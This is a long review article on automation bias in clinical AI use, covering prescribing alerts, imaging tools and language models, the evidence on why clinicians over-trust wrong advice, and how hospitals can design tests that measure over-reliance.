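# Automation Bias and Manipulation in Clinicians' Use of AI, and the Measures Against Them

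## Clinical AI tools and why clinicians may over-trust them

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own sound judgement. Psychologists studied it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. It has since become a concern in medicine, where doctors and nurses use clinical decision support (CDS), software that gives them patient-specific information, alerts or recommendations. Such software often helps, but when it is wrong, a clinician who has learned to rely on it may do worse than one who never had it.

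### The tools and who uses them

The most familiar tools are alerts in the electronic patient record. For example, a doctor who orders an antibiotic for a patient already taking a blood thinner may see a warning that the two drugs interact. The doctor can cancel the order, or override the warning and give a reason. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) called electronic prescribing routine and its decision support among the most common that clinicians encounter. Many of these alerts follow fixed rules, while others come from statistical models trained on past patients' records.

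Other tools mark findings on images. In stroke care, software examines a CT scan of the brain's arteries and alerts the team when it detects a blocked large vessel. Such software is now common in the United States. In *Current State of Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Implementation in Neuroradiology Departments*, Wintermark, Allen and colleagues (2026) found that 81% of the departments they surveyed reported using AI, mostly for stroke. The figure is lower in breast imaging, where about 47% of 215 specialists said they had adopted AI for cancer detection, according to the AuntMinnie radiology news article *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*.

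The newest tools are language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text in reply to text. A doctor types a question, such as which antibiotic suits a pregnant patient with a penicillin allergy, and gets a written answer within seconds. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, works this way and includes citations in its answers.

For its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Of those who answered the relevant question, 72% had at least one AI application in their practice. The headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers. The most common application was summarising medical research and standards of care, which 39% of physicians used AI for, up from 13% in 2024. This is the survey category closest to asking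 a language model a clinical question. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis.

### The clinician as the safeguard

Clinical AI tools are expected to make some errors, and the usual reassurance is that a trained person will check the output before it affects the patient. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identifies explainable AI and human oversight as the safeguards proposed most often. Explainable AI is software that shows grounds for its output. Human oversight, often a legal requirement, means that a person can understand, question and override a system's output. Both safeguards depend on a clinician noticing that something is wrong and acting on it.

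Clinicians are not in a position to detect some failures of AI tools. Hundreds of US hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had independently evaluated it. The model produces alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how a model performs across a population. Clinicians are also expected to resist manipulation, in which a tool deliberately steers its users by hiding its aim or exploiting a weakness in judgement.

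Clinicians could catch the remaining errors with the information at hand, but automation bias is the main reason to doubt that they will.

### One patient and the errors around her medicine

*Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the patient-safety magazine PSQH, describes a hospital patient who had an order for 300 mg of Dilantin, an epilepsy drug. The screen on the ward's computer-controlled dispensing cabinet instead showed diltiazem, which slows the heart and lowers blood pressure. The nurse noticed that the screen disagreed with the handwritten entry in the medication record, but assumed the screen was right. The patient received one 300 mg dose of long-acting diltiazem. The mistake came to light the next morning, when her blood pressure and heart rate were dangerously low. A dispensing cabinet is far simpler than a language model, but a clinician using either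 can face the same choice between a machine's output and good evidence against it.

The nurse made a commission error, which means following wrong advice from a tool. An omission error is missing something because the tool did not flag it. Suppose the nurse on the same ward had picked up diltiazem by accident, and the cabinet, which normally sounded a warning when a drug did not match the order, stayed silent. A nurse with no such cabinet would have compared the label with the record, but this nurse takes the silence as clearance and gives the drug. Silence may be more dangerous than wrong advice. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says that automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal.

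In both versions the nurse shows over-reliance, which is accepting advice that should be rejected. The opposite error, under-reliance, is rejecting sound advice. If the screen had been right and the handwriting out of date, a nurse who distrusted the cabinet and followed the handwriting would also have harmed the patient. A hospital therefore gains little by teaching staff to be suspicious of everything a tool produces.

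Lyell and colleagues measured all of this in one experiment on prescribing alerts. They gave 120 medical students in their last two years of training nine written cases each, with a list of medicines to prescribe. Every list contained one medicine that was plainly dangerous for that patient. Three cases had no alerts and three had correct alerts. In the other three, the software failed to flag the dangerous medicine and wrongly flagged a safe one.

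| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld the safe medicine (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The 8.3% is under-reliance, since those students overrode a correct warning. The last column is over-reliance, which is hard to excuse because the researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally incorrect and that they should always double-check, and a standard drug reference was available from the same screen. Students are not experienced prescribers, as their 49.1% without alerts shows, so the exact percentages will not carry over to a hospital ward. The columns can still be usefully compared because the same students worked under all three conditions.

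### From the cockpit to the clinic

Pilots encountered automation bias before clinicians did because aviation automated earlier. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested working pilots in simulated flights in airline-type cockpits, and later medical research adopted their definition of the bias. They wrote that it produces errors when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", relying on the cue instead of looking for themselves.

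People also miss things without automation, so Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, compared people doing the same task with and without an automated aid. Eighty undergraduates flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that required a response. Half of them had an aid that announced the events, but it stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the experimenters had told them that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

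Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. Anyone comparing only these totals would choose the aid, perhaps rightly, but would miss that it had created a kind of error that hardly existed before.

In 2012, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published the first systematic review of automation bias in medical decision support. In *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, the doctoral thesis behind that review, Goddard (2012) pooled four health-care studies that compared clinicians who received wrong advice with clinicians who received none. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Clinicians were often wrong without advice, in 172 of 407 decisions, and wrong advice raised the error rate by roughly 12 percentage points, to 231 of 427. The 26%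 figure mostly reflects computer readings of electrocardiograms (ECGs), the tracings of the heart's electrical activity, because three of the four studies, carrying 87% of the statistical weight, concerned these readings. People nevertheless often quote it as a general figure for decision support.

*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of computer-read ECGs in which clinicians accepted a mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

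Goddard preferred to count how often a clinician had the right answer, consulted the tool and switched to a wrong one, because the clinician would not have made that mistake anyway. Four studies reported such switches, in 6% to 11% of cases. In one of them, by Westbrook in 2005, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50% after clinicians used the system, while 7% of cases went from right to wrong. Clinicians consulted these tools for text answers, which makes the tools more similar to today's language models than the ECG machines are. None of the four studies had a control for this effect. Goddard also found that studies rarely stated how accurate the tool was, and concluded that researchers had often proposed automation bias but seldom set out to test it.

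### Why clinicians may over-trust a tool

The most common explanation for automation bias is that people save effort where they can. Checking takes work, and the machine has already supplied an answer. Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the research in *Automation bias and verification complexity* and linked the bias to cognitive load, the amount a task demands of attention and memory. Direct tests have given this explanation less support. Lyell and colleagues made some of their prescribing cases much more demanding, with eight medicines instead of three and 17 pieces of patient information instead of six, and interrupted the students in others with a dose calculation. Neither change had a significant effect on errors. In Skitka's experiment, students with and without the aid found the task equally hard and reported equal effort. Lyell and colleagues also mention a finding from other laboratories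 that some people look at all the information they need and still follow the wrong advice, as the nurse with the diltiazem did after seeing the handwritten entry.

Time pressure has some of the thinnest evidence of any proposed cause of over-trust, although it sounds like the most plausible one to anyone who has worked a night shift. Goddard cites a 2001 study by Sarter, which suggested that hurried users lean towards the machine's advice. Research on automation complacency, in which people pay less attention to a machine that has usually been right, offers indirect support. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift.

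A tool may also change who feels responsible. PSQH describes users mentally handing the machine both the task and the duty to monitor it. In a questionnaire after Skitka's experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility had followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more unannounced events (0.44). Because they answered after making the errors, some may only have been explaining what they had done. In a second experiment, with 48 people working alone and 48 pairs, working with a partner made no difference to either kind of error. Goddard found two studies in which making people accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias and one in which it did not, though in that study the people who already felt accountable made fewer errors.

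The role of perceived authority is less clear. Goddard cites 2003 work by Dzindolet that found people predisposed to trust an automated aid over a human one, and 2005 work by Dreiseitl in which physicians accepted a system's advice more readily when they were unsure of their own diagnosis. But in an experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. Doctors may defer to confident advice from any source. People can also over-rely on an aid without overestimating it. Skitka's students guessed that their aid announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, but they still over-relied on it.

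Clinicians who know the medical task well tend to be better at recognising bad advice, but familiarity with the AI tool can make them worse at it because they monitor the tool less closely.

The difficulty of checking may matter most for language models. Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis, when the advice was hard to verify. Sánchez suggests that the bias could differ between tools because a radiologist can easily check a mark on a mammogram by looking at the spot, whereas checking a diagnosis in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making it. Citations only partly solve this. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 early studies of that service, found no fabricated references but did find misinterpretations of correctly cited sources, which a doctor can detect only by reading the source. Sánchez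 labels the explanation a hypothesis. The prescribing experiment does not settle it, because Lyell and colleagues varied how much the students had to check but kept the reference book that held the answer within easy reach.

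## How to measure over-reliance on a tool

Measuring whether clinicians over-rely on a tool requires knowing which of its outputs were wrong. On a ward, nobody knows this at the time, and often they never find out. Testers therefore use cases with known answers and arrange for the tool to be wrong on some of them.

### Running the test

A test of over-reliance first measures the clinicians' unassisted accuracy, which is how often they are right on the same cases without the tool. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, when memory of the images should have faded, the experts repeated the task with an AI system's estimates on the screen. The researchers compared each expert's two answers to count how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement.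 The rate was about 7%, within the 6% to 11% that Goddard found in older studies.

Because everyone in this design works unaided first, practice may explain some of the later improvement. Testers can avoid this by randomly assigning clinicians to work with or without the tool, but they then need more clinicians and cannot tell who would have been right without the advice.

A simpler method is a decide-first test, which asks clinicians for their own judgement on each case just before showing them the tool's advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors prescribed for simulated patients, saw the AI's recommended doses and could then revise their own. They changed the prescription in 105 of 228 trials. If the tool on the ward shows its advice immediately, a decide-first test measures a different workflow from the one the hospital will use.

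The tool's performance should also be measured on its own. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and advised researchers to measure the clinicians alone, the AI alone and the two together. An experiment on sepsis treatment, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), compared critical care physicians who had AI advice with unaided physicians and with the result of always following the AI. The researchers arranged the possible treatments on a grid and counted both choices that matched the AI's suggestion and choices next to it. Advice can move a doctor towards a neighbouring treatment that the tool never mentioned, which a count of exact matches would miss.

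The test cases should resemble the hospital's own patients, vary in difficulty and have undisputed answers. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) used eight chest X-rays chosen by a panel of radiologists from several institutions. Two had abnormalities in places where readers often miss them, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. Physicians did much worse on those two with wrong advice than with right advice. A test with only easy cases would make clinicians seem better at catching errors than they are.

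The best wrong outputs to test with are ones the tool has actually produced. If there are too few, testers write seeded errors, which are deliberately wrong outputs. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, describes one from Qazi and colleagues' trial of language-model advice. The patient had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The seeded advice suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, and cited a muscle test that the doctors had never received. The suggestion sounds plausible, but a careful reader can catch the error from the case notes. Some seeded errors should be failures to flag a problem, because a test made only of wrong statements cannot detect omission errors.

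A seeded error is useless if it is so absurd that nobody would follow it, or if experts disagree about whether it is wrong. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* first tested its six simulated sepsis cases on other doctors and found 93% agreement with its ratings of the AI recommendations as safe or unsafe.

Testers should also use the same screen that the hospital will install, because over-reliance can differ greatly between output formats. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians saw language-model output in several formats. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, physicians followed the diagnosis in 30.6% of cases with the standard output and in 80.0% when the model gave a list of possible diagnoses.

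Researchers should randomise which clinicians get the tool and which cases come with wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues randomised the advice separately for each physician, so the same X-ray came with right advice for some and wrong advice for others. If the wrong advice had always come with the hardest X-rays, errors caused by difficulty would have looked like over-reliance. Clinicians should know that the tool can be wrong, as they would in practice, but not how often or on which cases.

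Scorers should not know which doctors had the tool or what it advised. This matters little when each case has one right answer, but more when scorers have to judge written reasoning. *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), the registry entry for Qazi's trial, sets out a points system for blinded reviewers. Doctors earn points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings that support or oppose each one, for their final diagnosis and for the next steps they propose. Their score can therefore drop when their reasoning is less thorough, even if the final diagnosis is still right.

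Scorers should therefore also record whether the clinician gave the same wrong answer as the tool. This gives the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that clinicians follow. Some clinicians would have made the same mistake without the tool, so the rate is more informative when compared with the share of unassisted clinicians who gave that answer.

Finally, whoever runs the test should report results separately for right and wrong advice. Only 13 of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed did so, and just two measured how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice. Some designs make such a comparison impossible. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, covers an experiment on diagnosing strep throat in which the AI's recommendations were always correct, so a doctor who accepted them all without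 reading them would have been indistinguishable from an ideal user.

Doses and percentages need another measure, because a clinician can move part of the way towards the tool's number. Researchers call this the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (tool's estimate − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees the tool's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has moved halfway towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved about 30% of the way towards advice, and a study of family doctors assessing cancer risk with AI in which the average weight was 0.54. Neither number is a sign of over-reliance on its own, since moving halfway towards good independent advice is sensible. The weight is worrying if it stays just as high when the advice is wrong. It cannot be calculated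 when the first estimate equals the tool's, because the formula then divides by zero.

### From test results to a decision

Once the results are split by right and wrong advice, a short formula shows whether the tool improves accuracy. Suppose the tool is right with probability p. Clinicians are right with probability a after correct advice and with probability b after wrong advice. Then:

assisted accuracy = pa + (1 − p)b

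If u is their unassisted accuracy, the tool helps only when pa + (1 − p)b is greater than u. Rearranging gives the break-even point:

p > (u − b) ÷ (a − b)

Suppose clinicians are right 80% of the time unaided, 92% of the time after correct advice and 50% of the time after wrong advice. The break-even point, the tool accuracy at which they do as well with advice as without it, is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (0.92 − 0.50), or 0.71. A tool below that point makes these clinicians less accurate, even if it is right most of the time.

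| How often the tool is right | Clinicians alone | Tool alone | Clinicians with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 77.3% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 83.6% |
| 90% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 87.8% |

In the middle row the clinicians and the tool do better together than either does alone. In the bottom row the tool helps the clinicians, but they would score higher still by accepting everything it produced. They catch half of its errors, but they also reject or wrongly change 8% of its correct advice, and its correct advice far outnumbers its errors. With these values of a and b, accepting everything scores higher whenever the tool is right more than about 86% of the time.

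Real results can show the same pattern. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, GPT-4 alone reached a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 76% for physicians using it. The summary also cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which collaboration between humans and AI improved results when the humans were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. A hospital that tests clinicians with and without a tool, but not the tool alone, will not notice if under-reliance is its larger problem.

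The formula simplifies by treating u, a and b as fixed. A tool's real errors may fall on cases that clinicians also find hard, where u and b would both be lower than on cases that testers picked at random for seeding. This is another reason to use the tool's real errors when there are enough of them.

Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. Consider 1,000 cases in the bottom row of the table. On the 900 with correct advice, right answers rise from 720 to 828, a gain of 108. On the 100 with wrong advice, they fall from 80 to 50, a loss of 30. The net gain is 78 right answers, but the tool might mostly correct the names of harmless rashes, while its wrong advice mostly leads doctors to send home people with early sepsis. Patients are worse off overall if an average new error does more than 3.6 times the harm of an average error prevented (108 divided by 30). If it does five times the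 harm, the tool must be right about 93% of the time to break even, compared with 71% when all errors are equally harmful.

Testers can ask scorers to grade the likely harm of each answer as well as its correctness. BIDMC's *Better Together* (2025), a news release from the Boston hospital Beth Israel Deaconess, reports a randomised trial that did this. Reviewers saw potential for mild to moderate harm in 3.7% of answers from physicians with a chatbot and 5.3% of answers from those without one, but the potential for severe harm was nearly identical in the two groups. A committee would want both figures, because a change in severe harm could outweigh a much larger change in mild harm.

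### How many readings the test needs

Suppose a hospital expects a false acceptance rate near 30% and wants to estimate it to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. By the usual formula for a proportion, it needs 1.96² × 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 0.10², or about 81, readings in which the AI's advice is wrong, where a reading is one clinician judging one case.

Those 81 readings have to be independent, as if 81 clinicians had each judged one case. In practice each clinician reads several cases, and one clinician's readings resemble each other because some clinicians check more than others. Correcting for this means multiplying 81 by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of wrong-advice readings per clinician and r is the correlation between them. With seven readings each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.6 and the total is about 130. That requires 19 clinicians, each of whom also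 needs enough cases with correct advice to keep the test believable.

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, but the X-ray experiment provides a rough check. Gaube and colleagues gave each physician two cases with wrong advice. Among radiologists, 27.54% got both wrong and 28.26% got both right, which implies a correlation of about 0.12 between the same physician's results on the two cases. The shares for physicians in internal and emergency medicine imply about 0.13.

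Two cases with wrong advice per person are far too few to identify the staff who over-rely on a tool. The researchers called physicians "susceptible" if they got both of these cases wrong. But radiologists got about half of them wrong, so roughly a quarter of radiologists would have missed both by chance alone.

Adding clinicians does not make up for having too few cases. If all 19 clinicians read the same seven wrong outputs, the result is a precise estimate for those seven but a poor guide to the tool's other errors. Spreading the wrong advice over more cases takes little extra work. Showing that the tool improves accuracy takes many more readings than measuring false acceptance. For the conventional 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 87.8%, each group needs about 345 readings, even before correcting for several readings per clinician.

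### What makes a result misleading

Many well-known experiments have no unassisted arm. Every physician in the X-ray experiment had advice on every case, and both groups in Qazi's trial could consult a language model. Such experiments show that wrong advice leads to worse answers than right advice, which would be true of almost any advice that people read. They do not show whether clinicians did worse than they would have unaided. They estimate a and b in the formula but not u, so nobody can calculate the break-even point. Sánchez classes results from trials that lack the necessary comparison as signals, which suggest a hypothesis but do not establish it.

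Most tests also give wrong advice far more often than a hospital would hope to see in daily use. The advice was wrong on a quarter of the cases in the X-ray experiment and on half of them for the group with seeded errors in Qazi's trial. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, where members of the public looked for fractures on X-rays, it was wrong on 40% of trials. Testers raise the error rate to save time. If a tool were wrong on only 2% of cases, they would need 6,500 readings to collect 130 with wrong advice.

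Frequent errors in the test's advice distort the overall score. With the values used above, clinicians would score 71% in a test where half the advice was wrong, well below their unaided 80%, although the same tool would help them if it were right 90% of the time on the ward. A committee can correct for this by taking a and b from the test and using the tool's real accuracy for p.

People behave differently when they meet many errors, and arithmetic cannot correct for this. Someone who has caught three mistakes in ten cases will check the eleventh. After months of good advice, the same person may have stopped checking, so b is probably lower on the ward than in the test. Testers can reduce the problem by starting with a long run of correct outputs, though an afternoon of them only weakly reproduces the effect of months. Of the 45 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues, only one followed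 clinicians' decisions with AI over time.

In nearly all of these experiments, no patient could come to harm. Clinicians answering vignettes (written patient cases) on a website may read them less carefully than they would read a real chart, which would exaggerate over-reliance. They may also be more alert than usual because they know they are being tested, which would hide it. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies in real clinical settings, and 12 of the 45 studies they reviewed used a simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled.

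Deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice about real patients would be dangerous, so physical simulation is a reasonable compromise. In the eye-tracking experiment, doctors examined a mannequin and reviewed patient data at a simulated bedside, then a researcher playing the nurse asked them for a prescription.

### Whether a person's wrong advice does the same harm

Responding to Qazi's trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) argued that wrong information harms reasoning whoever gives it. If so, a fall in performance after wrong AI advice is not by itself evidence of automation bias, since a doctor might have done just as badly after a wrong suggestion from a senior colleague. The same objection applies to much of this research.

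Researchers can test whether clinicians defer more to machines than to people by giving them the same advice and changing only its label. Gaube and colleagues did this with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some physicians believed it came from an AI system and others believed it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice sharply reduced diagnostic accuracy among both the radiologists and the other physicians. The label made no significant difference to accuracy in either group, and wrong advice did not reduce accuracy significantly more under the AI label than under the human one. However, each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

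A randomised study of internal medicine faculty from October 2026 had a similar result with consultation advice, the kind a doctor seeks from a specialist. According to the news report *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), the physicians rated AI-generated advice as highly as human advice and adopted its recommendations at nearly identical rates, whichever source they believed it came from. This extends the finding from X-rays to written advice, but it supports the objection less directly than the X-ray experiment does, because physicians could adopt advice from both sources equally often overall and still differ in how often they adopt wrong advice.

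Other experiments measured opinions of the advice, and these vary much more. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, 83 psychiatrists rated summaries of clinical notes lower when they believed AI had written them, whether or not the summaries were correct. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, where all the advice was correct, physicians rated it higher when it was labelled as coming from AI. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians judged language models' answers to difficult medical questions, and their median satisfaction was 4 out of 5 whether or not they knew the source. The public may be warier. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) found in two studies with 2,280 participants that people rated identical advice as less reliable and were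 less willing to follow it when they thought AI was involved.

Clinicians' opinions are a poor guide to what they do. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment also rated AI-labelled advice as worse, but the label did not change how well they diagnosed. A committee that only surveyed them would have concluded that they were too sceptical to over-rely on AI. A test should therefore record both opinions and decisions. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) did this with 68 nurses and physicians, measuring their trust in the AI's recommendation and whether they accepted or rejected it for each of 21 vignettes.

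Two studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues did find a difference in behaviour. Clinicians with negative attitudes towards AI accepted advice more often when they thought it came from a person. This too is the opposite of deferring more to machines than to people.

An experiment that has an unassisted arm as well as separate arms for human and AI advice can show both how far advice moves clinicians and whether its source matters. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* divided the work of 86 intensive-care doctors among an unassisted baseline arm, an arm with information from peers and two arms with AI recommendations, one of them with explanations. Doctors in different arms prescribed for the same patients. Compared with the baseline, information from peers moved the fluid dose by an average of 70 ml an hour, and AI recommendations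 without explanations moved it by 90 ml. Only the shifts in the AI arms were statistically significant.

The present evidence largely supports Zwaan and colleagues on wrong statements, but their argument fits missing alerts less well. In the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, the software made no false claim about the dangerous medicine but failed to warn about it, and students prescribed it more often than they did without software. A missing alert could count as wrong information when the system normally gives warnings, but a human adviser rarely watches every prescription, so the comparison with a colleague is much weaker here.

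Physicians also get advice from colleagues differently than from software. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually look at a case themselves before asking for a second opinion, and that they can discuss it with the person who gives it. Software may show its answer before they have looked. The label experiments present both kinds of advice in the same way, so they show that the word "AI" has little effect on reliance, but they don't measure the effect of working with an AI tool, which could be larger.

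The cause of the harm matters little to a hospital deciding whether to use a tool. If b is far below u, wrong advice is preventing correct diagnoses, whatever the reason clinicians follow it. The objection matters more for choosing a remedy, because lowering clinicians' trust in AI may do little if they would follow advice from any source. It also matters for the comparison group. Clinicians without the tool often ask a colleague or search online, and these sources are sometimes wrong too, so the unassisted arm should let them use whatever help they would normally have.

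## What wrong AI suggestions do to doctors reading images

The usual reference for automation bias in image reading is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In this experiment, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from a normal breast to probable cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, although the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

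| Radiologists | Correct grades after a right suggestion | Correct grades after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment did not measure how accurate the readers were without one. If we assume that the inexperienced readers would have graded 60% of the mammograms correctly unaided, the break-even formula gives a minimum tool accuracy of 67%. If we assume 70%, the minimum rises to 84%.

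Sánchez considers the experiment good evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not an estimate of how large the effect is in routine screening, partly because so many of the suggestions in the experiment were wrong.

### Experience and false alarms

The inexperienced radiologists had more reason to defer to the AI. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*, they gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own grading skill two out of ten. They were also much more likely than very experienced radiologists to follow a suggestion that rated a breast as more suspicious than it was.

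False alarms on brain scans had a similar effect, this time in a study that included unassisted readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked harmless variations in the arteries. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable 63.3% of the time without AI, but only 23.3% of the time with it. The figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

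*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 radiology residents at two stages of training. The residents read 15 fictional breast-imaging cases written by ChatGPT and checked by two radiologists. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and about half of the estimates were deliberately wrong. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a routine yearly scan, in 77.3% of cases with a sound estimate and 45.3% of cases with a wrong one. In cancer cases, they chose correctly 23 times out of 25 when the estimate was sound and 12 times out of 25 when it was too low. Residents in their last two years, who had all completed a breast-imaging rotation, were about as accurate with wrong estimates (89.3%) as with sound ones (90.7%).

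Surprisingly, the senior residents resisted the wrong suggestions, while the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment did not. The format probably explains much of the difference. The residents read written descriptions of the findings, not images, and the wrong estimates were at least 33 percentage points away from the sound ones. A resident who knows the grading rules can see that the description and the percentage do not match, whereas a radiologist looking at a mammogram has to find and judge the abnormality before noticing any conflict.

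In 19.4% of the cases that residents graded correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still chose the next step that the estimate implied. A hospital that tests only whether its doctors describe findings correctly could miss this error.

### Cancers that the software leaves unmarked

Experience seems to help less when the software misses a cancer, because no mark prompts the radiologist to look again. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme in England, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first judged 60 mammograms without AI while cameras tracked their eyes, then six weeks later judged the same 60 with a commercial AI product that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy cases in which it raised a false alarm.

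On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (ten cancers) without AI to 39% (five or six) with it. Despite the small number of readers, this is stronger evidence of harm than the 2023 experiment, because a real product made these errors and the unassisted round shows that the readers could have caught many of them.

The false alarms had the opposite effect to automation bias. Readers correctly cleared 21% of those 14 healthy cases without AI and 39% with it. An example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests why. The AI had put three marks on a normal mammogram, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall alone, but only two did so with the AI. The software displayed a mark for any score of 10 or more, so readers may have taken a low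 score as reassurance. The researchers counted this case as a false alarm, though a score of 10 indicates much less suspicion than a score of 90.

Both results could also have arisen if the readers had become generally more reluctant to recall women in the second round, since they would then have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy breasts. This can't be ruled out, because all ten readers worked without AI first and no comparison group read the cases twice without it. Greater reluctance could explain part of the fall in sensitivity, but probably not all 32 percentage points.

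The eye-tracking data do not establish how readers missed the cancers. Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the readers' visual search contracted when the AI gave a reassuring output. But their rate of fixations (pauses of the gaze) fell only from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, about 6%, while detection fell by almost half. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it, much as people in other experiments looked at all the evidence and still followed wrong advice.

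*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the readers' gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. If an absence of marks makes people relax, the readers should also have relaxed over healthy mammograms that the AI correctly left unmarked. The test set had only six of those, too few to tell whether they did. The readers also had little experience working with AI, so they may have checked more than regular users would.

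A developer could make the software mark more areas so that it missed fewer cancers, but doctors took longer to read cases with many marks. The median was 34 seconds for cases with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds for cases without any.

### Overturned judgements and shifted estimates

When advice shifts a person's judgement part of the way towards it, psychologists call this anchoring. Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring separately from automation bias in their experiment on tumour-cell percentages. They fitted a statistical model of how the experts combined their own first estimate with the AI's, and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own.

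The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall. But a pathologist who gives the AI's wrong numbers as much weight as its right ones may make many modest errors that never show up as overturned judgements.

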